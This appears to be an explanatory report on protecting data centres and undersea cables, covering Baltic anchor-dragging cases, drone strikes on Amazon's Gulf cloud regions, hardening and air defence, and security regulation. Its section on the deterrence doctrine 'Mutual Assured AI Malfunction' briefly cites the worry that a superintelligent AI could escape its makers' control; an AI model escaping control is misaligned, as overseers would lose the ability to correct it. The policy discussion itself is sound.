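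PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage* reports that the ship dragged its anchor over about 130 kilometres of seabed, crossing nine cables and a gas pipeline. It kept moving for about two hours after Finnish authorities first contacted the crew. The court ordered the captain and bosun to pay about €1.9 million in compensation.

Prosecutors did not allege that the captain had explicitly ordered anyone to lower the anchor, and neither news report mentions evidence of orders from the Russian state. A finding that the men knew about the dragging does not establish that they wanted to disable the cables. Both men denied wrongdoing.

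In the *Eagle S* case, prosecutors argued that the officers had knowingly neglected their duties on a ship with badly worn anchor equipment, but did not accuse them of setting out to cut cables. The court dismissed the case in October 2025 because it considered the event an incident of navigation, which only the ship's flag state or the officers' home countries could try, according to its notice, *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025).

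The Helsinki Court of Appeal overturned that decision in August 2026. Martin reports that the court accepted that the anchor might have fallen by accident, but not that the later damage was accidental, because the crew had falsely told the authorities that both anchors were secure and then sailed on. The three officers have since left Finland, so a conviction might have little practical effect on them.

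China led the investigation of the *Yi Peng 3*, and Sweden took part only as an observer, according to the Associated Press' *Swedish report finds no evidence a Chinese-flagged ship intentionally damaged Baltic Sea* (2025). The Swedish investigators' failure to find evidence of intent therefore only weakly supports the view that the damage was accidental. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) thought several factors pointed to sabotage, including how far the ship had dragged its anchor, though it did not rule out an accident. Distance alone cannot show intent, because the *Eagle S* dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres after what may have been an accidental fall.

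Investigators had more evidence in the case of the *Vezhen*. They had the ship's black box and video footage of the anchor that had dropped from its bracket, and they concluded that the damage was accidental, according to the Swedish Security Service's *Investigation into gross sabotage has been closed* (2025).

Hong Kong prosecutors withdrew the damage charge against the captain of the *Newnew Polar Bear* in November 2026 after failing to contact several witnesses in mainland China. He paid a fine of HK$4,000 ($510) for two safety offences, according to PortNews' *Hong Kong drops Baltic gas pipeline damage charge against Chinese boxship captain*. The withdrawal was not a finding that he was innocent of causing the damage.

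Officials from several countries around the Baltic and North Seas told Martin's news outlet that their governments were increasingly confident that the incidents were accidents. They spoke before the *Fitburg* verdict, so their view calls for caution in that case, but the verdict does not change the evidence in the others. The cause matters less to a cable owner than to a court, because a spare route is just as useful after an accident as after sabotage.

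### Patrols, sensors, repair ships and spare routes

The incidents led Baltic countries to increase patrols and monitoring with NATO's support (The Maritime Executive, *Captain Pleads Not Guilty as China Prosecutes for Baltic Cable Damage*, 2026). NATO's operation, Baltic Sentry, began on 14 January 2025 and uses frigates, patrol aircraft and naval drones.

Three of the five incidents in the table happened within ten weeks, the last of them twelve days after the Baltic Sentry patrols began. The next came eleven months later, when the *Fitburg* caused damage despite the patrols. The patrols may have deterred some ships or made their crews more careful, but five incidents are too few to show this, and Finland's seizure of the *Eagle S* could have had the same effect.

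Patrols may be more useful for limiting how many cables one ship can damage. The *Eagle S* broke a power cable at 12:26, and the authorities contacted the ship at 15:20. It then broke four telecoms cables between 18:04 and 18:44. A patrol vessel that stopped the ship within two and a half hours of that contact would have saved all four. Patrols are a form of area protection, like police work on land. However, a government may be reluctant to stop a foreign ship in international waters when the law is unclear.

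Better sensors could have given the authorities more time. Nearly three hours passed between the first break and the call to the ship. Tracking systems can warn of a vessel that slows unexpectedly near a cable, and operators can use some fibre cables as sensors, because vibrations slightly alter the light that returns along them. These warnings help only if someone can contact or reach the ship in time.

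The number of repair ships matters most when several cables break together. If four cables failed on the same night and each repair took ten days, one ship would finish the last repair after 40 days, and two ships would finish after 20. After an earthquake near Taiwan broke many cables in 2006, repairs took 49 days, according to Rough. The European Union's action plan on cable security, published in February 2025, proposes closer monitoring of the seabed, money for new cables and a reserve fleet of repair ships, which would help after accidents as well as attacks.

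New cables provide spare routes only if they are far enough from the old ones. The *Fitburg* crossed nine cables on one voyage, so a ship like it could also damage a tenth laid across the same stretch of seabed. A cable on a different sea route, or a land connection through another country, would offer more protection. As with spare computing, the owner has to reserve the capacity in advance.

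## Drones, missiles and other attacks that guards cannot stop

Even guards who could defeat any intruder would not have saved the data centres that Amazon lost in the Gulf in 2026. Kahn (2026) notes in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that most data-centre security is there to stop people on the ground. Against drones and missiles, an owner must rely on a stronger building, a government's air defence, or a backup somewhere the attacker cannot or will not strike.

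### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf regions

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had three availability zones in the UAE. The public service log of AWS (2026) shows that they did not all fail at once. At about 4.30 p.m. local time on 1 March, objects struck a data centre in one zone and started a fire. The fire brigade shut off the mains supply and the backup generators while it put the fire out. AWS told customers to use the other two zones, and said that anyone already running an application across several zones was unaffected.

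A second zone began to fail at about 10 a.m. the next day, some seventeen and a half hours after the first. At almost the same time, a zone in AWS's Bahrain region lost power. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE, and that a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged equipment there. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and in some cases water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

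The losses came at different times, although TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* calls them simultaneous. The gap matters because a customer who followed AWS's first advice might have moved into the zone that failed next.

The outages disrupted three large UAE banks, two payment firms and the ride and delivery app Careem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

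The third UAE zone kept running but became much less useful. For a time, customers could not start new machines there, though existing ones kept working. AWS had designed S3, its main storage service, to survive the loss of any one of the three zones. S3 worked normally with one zone down but failed often with two down. DynamoDB, a database service, also failed often, and many other AWS services depend on these two. Engineers changed the software so that by 3 March customers could save new files and read them back. Full access to older files required repairs to the damaged sites.

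AWS's estimates of the recovery time kept growing.

| Date in 2026 | Expected recovery | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|---|
| **1 March** | Several hours | Use the other two UAE zones or another region |
| **2 March** | At least a day | Recover from remote back-ups in other regions, ideally in Europe |
| **30 April** | Several months | Move whatever is still accessible out of the UAE; restore Bahrain's systems elsewhere from remote back-ups |
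| **15 September** | No date | Data held only in the first UAE zone, or only in Bahrain, is beyond recovery |

Companies that resell or build on AWS had to pass this advice on, and some were slow. Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) shows that the software company told its customers on the afternoon of 2 March to move to another zone, almost seven hours after AWS had said that nobody could start new machines anywhere in the region and had recommended leaving it. Red Hat changed its advice about four hours later.

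The Bahrain region stayed available for longer, which gave customers time to move. AWS urged them to leave after one zone was damaged, and most did so before the loss of a second zone in April made the whole region unavailable. Those weeks probably saved a lot of data. AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand and promised its next update for early 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). In mid-November 2026, AWS's log still listed both regions as disrupted.

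On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles. Nobody had independently verified the claim when Altawell (2026) reported it in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* later treated the strike as fact, but not the claim that it destroyed the site. The service record can't confirm or refute the claim because the region had already been offline for three months.

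On 11 March an Iranian outlet linked to the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 "tech targets" in four countries, including sites belonging to Microsoft, Google, IBM and Nvidia, according to *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. The same day, a strike on a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah disrupted pay for Iran's armed forces.

### Why distance between zones did not help

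Independent accidents rarely disable two zones at once, so a region that can keep running without one zone is well protected against them. But an attacker with two working weapons can deliberately disable two.

In its general description of its regions, Amazon says the zones are many kilometres apart but within 100 kilometres of one another. They are far enough apart that a fire, and usually a flood, would not affect more than one, and close enough to keep identical copies of the data. But published estimates of the range of the Shahed-136, the best-known Iranian attack drone, start at about 1,000 kilometres, so placing zones 90 kilometres apart instead of 20 gives little extra protection against it.

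Even keeping a second copy in another country was not enough. A company with one copy in the first UAE zone and the other in Bahrain, more than 400 kilometres from Dubai, would have lost both unless it moved one in time. Distance protects the second copy from an attacker only if it puts the copy beyond their reach or in a country they do not want to fight. By 3 March AWS was suggesting regions in the United States, Europe and Asia Pacific.

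### Hardening and burial

A reinforced roof or an underground hall can mean that a hit stops servers temporarily instead of destroying them. Since the strikes, UAE officials have hinted at underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, a 2026 paper from Brookings, another Washington think tank, lists reinforced construction, burial, jamming and air defence as available but costly measures that may not provide reliable protection against long campaigns of cheap drones or against damage to the power supply.

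Burying a data centre still leaves part of the system exposed, because the servers' heat has to reach the surface and power and fibre have to come down from it. The Lefdal Mine data centre in Norway cools its underground halls with cold water from a fjord, but the Gulf is far warmer. A buried centre there would still need a good deal of equipment above ground, and damage to that equipment could shut the centre down even if every server were intact.

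That would still be much better than what happened in Bahrain, because the owner could repair the cooling and the data would still be there. An owner who cannot afford to bury the servers might bury only the back-ups. A small reinforced room, sealed off from fire and water in the halls, costs far less than hardening a whole building. Where the law allows it, keeping a copy abroad serves the same purpose and is cheaper still.

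### What air defence can cover

An air defence battery covers everything within its range, so data centres built close together can share one. Ten scattered across a country could need as many as ten. The price is the same however many sites the battery covers, and no ordinary data centre could justify it. A new Patriot battery, the main American system against aircraft and missiles, costs about $1.1 billion with its missiles, according to a widely quoted estimate from 2022. That is 11 per cent of the price of a $10 billion AI campus, excluding wages.

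Clustering protects computing better than scattering it only as long as the defenders have enough interceptors. In this hypothetical comparison, an owner can put all the computing in ten neighbouring buildings protected by one air-defence battery, or in forty scattered sites with no air defence. The battery has 20 interceptors ready, and each has a 90% chance of stopping one drone. Every drone that gets through destroys a different building.

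| Drones in the attack | Share lost, ten defended buildings | Share lost, forty undefended sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 25% |
| 20 | 20% | 50% |
| 24 | 60% | 60% |
| 30 | 100% | 75% |

Against up to 20 drones, the cluster loses less than half as much as the scattered sites. Each additional drone faces no interceptor and destroys a tenth of the cluster, but only a fortieth of the scattered sites. Losses are equal at 24 drones. An attack of 40 would destroy everything under either arrangement, so dispersal helps against a large salvo only if there are more sites than weapons.

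Hardening moves the break-even point. If reinforced roofs meant each building took two drones to destroy, a 30-drone attack would destroy six of the ten clustered buildings instead of all of them. Losses among the forty scattered sites would also fall, from 75 per cent to 37.5 per cent, but their owner would have four times as many roofs to reinforce.

Defenders run short of interceptors because they cost far more than the drones they shoot down. Published estimates for a Shahed-136 mostly fall between $20,000 and $50,000. The US Army pays about $4 million for a PAC-3 MSE, the Patriot's most advanced interceptor, which is roughly the price of 114 drones at $35,000 each. Firing one can still make sense. If a drone is about to do $100 million of damage, a $4 million interceptor with a nine-in-ten chance of stopping it prevents $90 million of damage on average.

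The number of interceptors is a harder limit than their price. Lockheed Martin delivered about 600 PAC-3 MSEs in all of 2025. On a single night that September, Ukraine's air force counted more than 800 Russian drones and decoys. Defenders therefore try to save expensive interceptors for incoming missiles and use guns, jamming or small interceptor drones against cheap drones. Ukraine makes interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each, less than the drones they are meant to shoot down, but each crew covers a much smaller area than a Patriot battery. Such short-range defences are closer to point protection, and a single campus might be able to justify them.

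Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, has said that companies expanding in the Middle East may need missile defence at their data centres, according to Kahn. They may not get it in a war, because missile-defence batteries also have to cover cities, airports, oil terminals and military bases, and a government short of interceptors is unlikely to give data centres priority.

### Comparing the remedies

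| Remedy | What it can save | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardening or burial** | Servers and data on the site | The attacker uses heavier weapons, or the outside power or cooling stops |
| **Air defence** | Everything within range, including the service itself | The attack is larger than the stock of interceptors, or the government needs them elsewhere |
| **Greater distance within a country** | Service and data, after fires, floods and limited attacks | The weapons' range covers the whole country |
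| **Copies in another country** | Data, and the service if spare machines and links are ready | Cables fail, the law forbids it or the host becomes unfriendly |

Most owners would do best to start by keeping one up-to-date copy of their data out of range, which guards against permanent loss whatever happens to the building. Keeping the service running costs much more, because it takes idle computers as well as storage.

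The delay that worried American banks after 2001 would be longer between Dubai and Frankfurt. The cities are about 4,800 kilometres apart, so a signal would take at least 48 milliseconds to make the round trip, and a Gulf bank's copy in Frankfurt would lag slightly behind the original. The bank might lose the last few seconds of transactions in a strike, a small loss compared with Bahrain's.

Moving a service to Europe also makes its users more dependent on cables. According to Kahn, seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. When Kahn wrote, the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz were both in active conflict zones.

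### Government data abroad: Ukraine and Estonia

Ukraine made such copies legal only in February 2022, a week before the full-scale Russian invasion, when parliament changed a law that had kept government data out of the public cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Defending Ukraine* (2022) that an early Russian cruise-missile attack targeted a government data centre, and that within ten weeks officials had moved many of the central government's most important systems and data to cloud data centres across Europe. Amazon sent portable storage devices through Poland to carry data out. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved 270 applications and four petabytes (four million gigabytes) of data in under 45 days.

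If Smith is right about the target, Iran's attack was not the first deliberate air strike on data centres in a conflict, contrary to the belief Kahn reported in March 2026. Microsoft and Amazon both sell the service they were describing, so they are likely to stress its success. But Ukraine's government kept its main digital services running through years of bombardment, and CSIS says moving data inside and outside the country helped Ukraine fight.

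After the transfer, Ukrainians still need electricity and a mobile signal to use a register stored in Germany. Registers stored abroad are also still exposed to hackers. In December 2024 a cyber attack took Ukraine's state registers offline for weeks. The Russian hackers who claimed responsibility said they had also deleted copies in Poland. Officials restored the registers from back-ups, which suggests that the hackers exaggerated, but an attacker who deletes the original can also delete a foreign copy that is always connected.

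Estonia prepared much earlier, signing an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to set up a "data embassy", a set of servers under Estonian control in a government data centre there. The agreement gives the premises embassy-like protection, so Luxembourg's police may not enter or search them without Estonia's consent. The servers hold copies of ten priority databases, including the treasury's accounts and the population, land and business registers, so Estonia could still prove who its citizens were and what they owned if it lost its territory.

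Estonia chose ten databases because it could not afford to duplicate everything abroad, and anything outside those ten may have less protection. The embassy is also a single site. Its legal immunity restrains only Luxembourg's government, and a fire or a missile would destroy its servers. For Estonia this is a reasonable risk, since the same event would have to destroy the originals too for the data to be lost.

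Private companies rarely get such treaties. Brookings points out that host governments, even friendly ones, may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. A company that moves its records abroad, out of missile range, therefore has to check what the new host government can demand and whether its own regulator allows the records to leave.

### Deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI

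All the remedies so far are meant to prevent sabotage. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They reasoned that an AI far more capable than people could give one state lasting dominance over the others, or escape its makers' control. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, and would sabotage the project before it got that far.

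Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried state would begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage of training runs. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and finally strike data centres physically. Each government would know that the others could do this, so none would race for dominance. They think this stand-off already exists, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would not kill many people.

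This reverses the usual advice on protection, since anything that makes a project harder to sabotage weakens the threat. Suppose a state values winning the race at 100, would lose 30 if a rival wrecked its project, and gets nothing if it stays out. It will stay out only if the sabotage has more than about a 77 per cent chance of success (100 ÷ 130). A project on one campus that a rival has a 90 per cent chance of stopping is therefore not worth starting. If the same work ran at three sites, any one of which could finish it, and the rival had an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all three would be only 73 per cent (0.9³), and the project would be worth starting.

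Dispersal would also make each threat more dangerous to carry out, because stopping the project would take a bombing campaign instead of one strike. Construction may be the most dangerous period. A rival who saw bunkers going up around a large AI campus would know that sabotage was about to get harder, and so would have a reason to act early. But leaving the campus exposed for the sake of stability would also expose it to terrorists and criminals. Measures that stop a small group, such as guards and vetting, do little against a state's missiles, so they upset the stand-off less than burial or air defence would.

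Critics doubt that states could monitor rivals' AI progress well enough to make such threats work. Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments may miss a rival's decisive advance, or mistake ordinary progress for one and attack without cause. Counting chips and megawatts is not enough, because a better algorithm can produce the same advance with less computing power.

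*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, questions the analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side being able to strike back after an attack, so neither gains by going first. Under MAIM, each side threatens to strike before the other finishes developing its AI, which rewards haste. The threat also has to be believable, but bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an act of war against a nuclear power.

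A strike destroys machines, but the developer may have copies of the model elsewhere and could resume work after months of delay. Still, a government that expects to lose its largest campus may prefer making a deal with its rivals to racing them, even if it could eventually rebuild.

The Gulf strikes are relevant to only part of this argument. They show that a state much weaker than the United States can put an American company's cloud region out of service for more than half a year. But Iran attacked during a war, and said it did so because the cloud region supported American military operations. The United States knew that Iran had such weapons when it went to war, so the weapons had not deterred it.

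### Who should defend data centres abroad

An American company's data centre in the Gulf falls under the host country's air defence, but may be attacked because of what the American government does. In 2026, three institutions considered how to deal with this problem.

Emily Harding of CSIS argues that the United States should declare that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on itself, and respond to the first one with decisive force. The declaration would not name the companies. She also calls for better intelligence for them and suggests that the government consider acting as a backup insurer.

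Such a promise might restrain a government that wants to stay out of a war with the United States. It would have done little here, because American forces were already bombing Iran when the drones struck. The second zone in Bahrain went down in April, after weeks of that bombing. The promise is also vague, and a company that does not know whether it is covered cannot plan around it. Of Harding's proposals, earlier intelligence looks the most useful, because customers in Bahrain were able to move a great deal with a few weeks' notice.

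Brookings has not yet recommended who should defend data centres. Its paper is the first in a nine-month project on which computing work should be done in which countries, and on what conditions. Training can be done almost anywhere, while services that answer users work better near them, so training is easier to keep at home. Brookings warns that if the United States came to depend on training sites abroad, it might have to take on new commitments to defend them. It also says that no agreement with a host government can guarantee a site's physical safety. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google builds data centres abroad, but neither claim favours the company's interests.

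*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026), from the Payne Institute, a research centre at the Colorado School of Mines, recommends first that governments spread data centres geographically. It also recommends that they treat data centres as critical infrastructure and stop treating their defence as only a cybersecurity matter. What happened to Amazon's customers supports dispersal, provided that the sites are not all within range of the same weapons. Spreading more buildings around the Gulf would have given Iran more targets, though each would have mattered less.

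None of the three approaches fits the largest projects well. The UAE plans a 5-gigawatt AI campus, and OpenAI expected to use a fifth of it. Keeping a spare copy of that much computing in another country would be too expensive. OpenAI had not signed a lease by September 2026, more than a year after the announcement, according to Tom's Hardware. The delay may have other causes, but a tenant who doubts that anyone will defend the site can decline to move in.

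## Who chooses which sites to protect, and who pays

Most data centres belong to private companies, and an owner usually decides what to spend on guards by comparing their cost with its own likely losses. The owner may spend less than would be best for society, because it leaves out the harm that its outage does to other people. But it may spend too much on defences that attackers can see, because these benefit the owner even if they only divert an attack to another site.

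### Losses that fall on other people

Data centres serve 28 per cent of British businesses and 62 per cent of large ones, according to a UK government factsheet. The factsheet also describes an outage that badly disrupted patient care and cost a hospital trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending, not counting patients' losses.

After the Daejeon fire, auditors put the total damage at nearly six times the data centre's own estimate. Suppose the same ratio held for the campus whose owner would lose $1 billion in a successful attack. The 55-person guard force would save the owner more than it cost only if the yearly chance of an attack was above 1.15 per cent. Counting everybody's losses, the threshold would be about 0.19 per cent. If the chance was between those two figures, an owner who considered only its own losses would turn down guards that were worth their cost to society.

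Owners may also spend less on protection because their safety depends on their neighbours. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies this problem using airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but bags also arrive from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag from Malta that nobody inspected at Frankfurt or Heathrow.

In their two-firm example, an unprotected firm has a 20 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000 that starts on its own premises, and a 10 per cent chance of spreading a loss to the other firm. Protection costs 185 and protects a firm only against losses that start on its own premises. Two companies that share a data-centre building are in a similar position, since an intruder who gets in through one company's door may cut off the power to both.

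If the neighbour has protection, a firm buys it too, spending 185 to avoid an expected loss of 200. If the neighbour has none, a firm that buys protection pays 185 and still expects to lose 100 to trouble from next door, a total of 285. Doing nothing costs it 280, which is the 200 plus only 80 from next door, because the model treats two losses as no worse than one. The firm therefore does nothing. When both firms have protection, or neither does, neither gains by changing on its own, even though having none costs the pair 560 and having it costs them 370.

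A small fine for going without protection, just over 5, would be enough to make both firms choose protection, because it would then be cheaper whatever the neighbour does. Neither firm would have to pay the fine. Persuading one firm to protect first would also work, because the other would then follow.

A firm has less incentive to buy protection when one failure can reach every firm. By Kunreuther and Heal's formulas, an airline with nine unprotected rivals would buy protection at any price below about 181, because a bag can blow up only one plane. If the same ten firms shared a computer network, where a virus could spread from each firm to all the others, the limit would fall to about 77. A building's shared power room or cable entry is more like the computer network than the airline case.

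### Defences that move the attacker next door

Kunreuther and Heal assume that the chance of an attack stays the same whatever the firms do, and find that separate owners spend less on protection than a single owner of all the sites would. Bier lets the attacker react to the firms' choices and finds that separate owners spend more.

Suppose two neighbouring data centres, each worth 100, face one attacker who picks the easier target and always succeeds at a site without a fence. A fence costs 20 and cuts the attacker's chance of success to 90 per cent. Without fences, each owner expects to lose 50. An owner who builds one sends the attacker next door and pays only 20, so the neighbour has to build one too. Each then pays 20 and still expects to lose 45 to the attack. Together they spend 40 to reduce the expected damage by 10, which a single owner of both sites would not do.

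| | Fences that attackers can see | Losses that spread between firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither protects** | 50 each, 100 in total | 280 each, 560 in total |
| **Only one protects** | 20 for the protected owner, 100 for the other | 285 for the protected firm, 200 for the other |
| **Both protect** | 65 each, 130 in total | 185 each, 370 in total |

Bier calls this a "security race". It requires only that owners care less about each other's losses than about their own. The waste can grow with the number of sites. If a hundred such owners all had fences, they would have spent 2,000 to cut the expected damage from 100 to 90, and none could safely remove theirs, because the attacker would then choose that site.

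Both mistakes can happen at the same data centre. Attackers can easily compare fences, floodlights and gatehouses across sites, so owners have a private reason to buy them. Back-ups, separate cable routes and checks on contractors are mostly hidden from the road. They limit the harm to customers or stop trouble spreading to neighbours, so owners are more likely to need outside pressure to invest in them.

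The push can also come from a landlord, an insurer or a cloud company with many sites, because each gains little from moving an attacker from one of its buildings to another. An insurer that covers both firms in Kunreuther and Heal's example has a reason to require protection at both, although they agree with the common objection that insurance can make owners careless. Bier suggests that insurance could restrain a security race. An industry association could also encourage protection by refusing to deal with members that fall short. Brookings' *Interdependent Security*, however, says that such problems generally cannot be left to the market alone.

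Even when a government is in charge, separate agencies may make the decisions. Bier points out that an agency responsible for aviation may ignore the risk it pushes onto trains. In the United States, the American Security Project finds that the federal cybersecurity agency has separate protocols for water and information technology, both of which data centres need, but that no federal body is responsible for the link between them.

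Successful protection can also attract more people and assets to a place. Bier cites work by Keohane and Zeckhauser, who argued that people move to a city once the government has made it safer, which makes it a better target. Britain has named five AI Growth Zones for very large data centres, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for the House of Commons by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026). If the government guarded these zones especially well, companies would have another reason to build there, and an attacker who got through would do more damage.

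### The law at the end of 2026

In September 2024 Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, which gave operators closer contact with the government and its security agencies but no new legal duties. A bill that the government introduced in November 2025 would impose such duties. Clause 4 of UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would regulate data centres as essential services. The rules would apply to stand-alone data centres with at least 1 MW of computing load, and to those that a company runs only for itself with at least 10 MW, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce them.

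The bill was still changing in the autumn of 2026. Ministers tabled an amendment about AI-related incidents on 19 October, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports, and wrote to a House of Lords committee about the bill on 30 October. Clark and colleagues' briefing, dated 23 November, still has a section on "Government proposals for reform". British operators therefore probably began December without the new duties. Some details will have to wait for secondary legislation.

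Although the bill is about cybersecurity, it defines a data-centre service to include the building's power supply, cooling and security systems. Ofcom could therefore examine generators and gates as well as software.

The European Union divides the subject between two directives. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) covers physical threats, including sabotage. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to name their critical entities, which must assess their risks, protect themselves and report serious incidents. But it exempts digital infrastructure, including data centres, from most of these duties and leaves it to NIS2, the cybersecurity directive. NIS2 requires operators to protect their systems and the systems' physical surroundings against all hazards. It generally applies to companies with at least 50 staff, or with both turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. Britain is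 extending its own rules to data centres partly to match NIS2, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

A utility may have to protect a substation under the EU's law on physical resilience, while the data centre it supplies comes under a cybersecurity law.

Germany put CER into national law in early 2026 with an umbrella law on critical infrastructure, the KRITIS-Dachgesetz. It generally covers installations that serve at least 500,000 people and, like the directive, leaves most data centre duties to cybersecurity law. The cables that saboteurs damaged in Berlin that January supplied about 45,400 households. Berlin's grid as a whole is far above the threshold, but sabotage could cut all power to a smaller town whose grid the law does not cover.

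A US presidential memorandum of April 2024 lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors and gives each a lead agency that can set minimum security requirements. In June 2026 American data centres still had no sector of their own and fell under several of the 16, so different agencies might oversee them. The American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the 17th sector, with federal minimum standards for physical security and cybersecurity.

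Singapore has gone further on physical protection, where parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026 that will require large data centres to hold a licence. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that the licensing rules will cover physical security and recovery from fires, floods and power cuts. The regulator will be able to fine companies up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of their turnover in Singapore.

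| Regime | Whom it covers | Few sites or many |
|---|---|---|
| **UK bill, not known to be in force** | Data centres from 1 MW, or 10 MW if for the owner's use | A minimum for many |
| **EU, NIS2** | Most medium-sized and large operators | A minimum for many |
| **EU, CER** | Entities that each state names | A few, with data centres largely exempt |
| **Germany, 2026 law** | As a rule, installations serving 500,000 people | A few, with data centres largely exempt |
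| **Singapore, passed October 2026** | 10 MW, or S$100 million of yearly revenue from local users | A minimum for about two-thirds of sites |
| **United States, June 2026** | No separate sector for data centres | No common minimum |

None of these laws requires concentrated protection of data centres the way CIP-014 does for American substations. They set duties and leave each operator to decide what to spend. Britain's financial regulators have come closer to singling out a few suppliers. The Treasury has named five more technology suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system, and it expects the total to stay small, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. But the regulators oversee particular services that these suppliers provide, and this oversight does not fund guards at any site.

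### Sites just below a threshold

Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but costs so much that only owners of buildings with more than 100 storeys install it. If attackers target 99-storey buildings instead, society gains almost nothing.

A size threshold for data centres has the same weakness. Suppose the loss from an attack is proportional to a site's power capacity, and a rule makes every site above 10 MW impossible to attack successfully. An attacker who would have struck a 100 MW campus now has to choose a site just under 10 MW, which cuts the loss by about 90 per cent. If the largest site had been 11 MW, the rule would cut the loss by only about 9 per cent. A threshold therefore works best where the sites above it are much larger than those below.

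Singapore's threshold excludes about 23 of the country's 70 data centres, but a fairly small share of its computing. If each of the 23 needs less than 10 MW, together they need less than 230 MW, or 14 per cent of the national total of about 1,600 MW. Britain's threshold is lower, at 1 MW, or about one two-thousandth of the country's capacity, but it will cover many small sites and so give Ofcom more operators to check.

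An operator may also build just below a threshold to avoid the duties, for example with two 0.9 MW data centres instead of a single 1.8 MW one. Splitting a site this way disperses the assets but adds no spare capacity. Regulators can discourage it by applying the threshold to the combined capacity of the sites that one operator runs together.

Size is also an imperfect guide to importance, since a small site may run the login service for a large campus. Staff numbers are a worse guide, because data centres employ so few people. Clark and colleagues report that a £10 billion campus planned in Northumberland, with up to ten data centres, should create only 400 permanent jobs on site. NIS2's financial test covers many operators that its staff test would leave out.

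Britain's higher threshold for companies that run data centres only for themselves makes some sense, because they bear more of the loss and so have a stronger reason to prevent it. The argument is weaker for a bank or a hospital, whose customers or patients also suffer. The British bill would also let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services, which could bring in important companies that a size test might miss.

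### How politics spreads a budget

The US Congress guaranteed each state 0.75 per cent of a counter-terrorism fund. These guarantees took up about 40 per cent of the money, according to Bier. If the rest had been divided by population, Wyoming would have received about seven times as much per resident as New York.

Some states then did the same with their share. California gave each county a base of $5,000, enough to pay for a guard for twelve days at the $150,000 a year assumed earlier. An official from a rural county in Washington state complained, "We're getting stuff we won't use". Congress set up a separate programme for the cities at highest risk, but within about a year the list had grown from seven cities to 80, including several with fewer than half a million people.

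Bier, citing de Rugy, notes that no member of Congress from a small state gains by admitting that terrorists are unlikely to attack it. Protection was therefore dispersed, even though a single government paid for it. In 2007 Congress responded to some of the criticism with a law that lowered the guaranteed share in steps to 0.35 per cent, although of a larger total. A fund for protecting data centres would probably face similar pressure, because most politicians would have a data centre in their area and few would have a site that deserved most of the money.

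There is a reasonable case for giving every state something. Small states may refuse to vote for a programme that offers them nothing, so giving them a share can be the only way to get money to New York. Bier cites one economist who calls this "efficient" pork, but also another who observed that the 0.75 per cent minimum was higher than in most federal grant programmes. Officials from small states also argued that their citizens had the same right to protection as anyone else. Radios and rescue equipment bought for a terrorist attack are also useful in storms and fires, which are far more likely almost everywhere.

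A minimum standard for all sites also guards against a government's mistakes about what attackers want. For data centres, its value depends on what it requires. Because protection has high fixed costs, a few thousand dollars' worth of extra fencing at every site might not stop anyone. Reporting intrusions, checking contractors and keeping a copy of the data elsewhere cost much less and are useful even at a site with no guards. A government could require these measures widely and reserve guard forces for a few sites.

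### Dividing the bill

Suppose the campus in the earlier example has a 0.5 per cent chance of being attacked each year. The guard force would save its owner an average of $3.6 million a year, but it costs $8.25 million. If the total loss were six times the owner's, as the auditors' figures for Daejeon suggest, the average saving for everyone affected, including the owner, would be $21.6 million a year. The force would then be worth having, but someone would have to decide who should pay the $4.65 million a year that the owner has no reason to spend.

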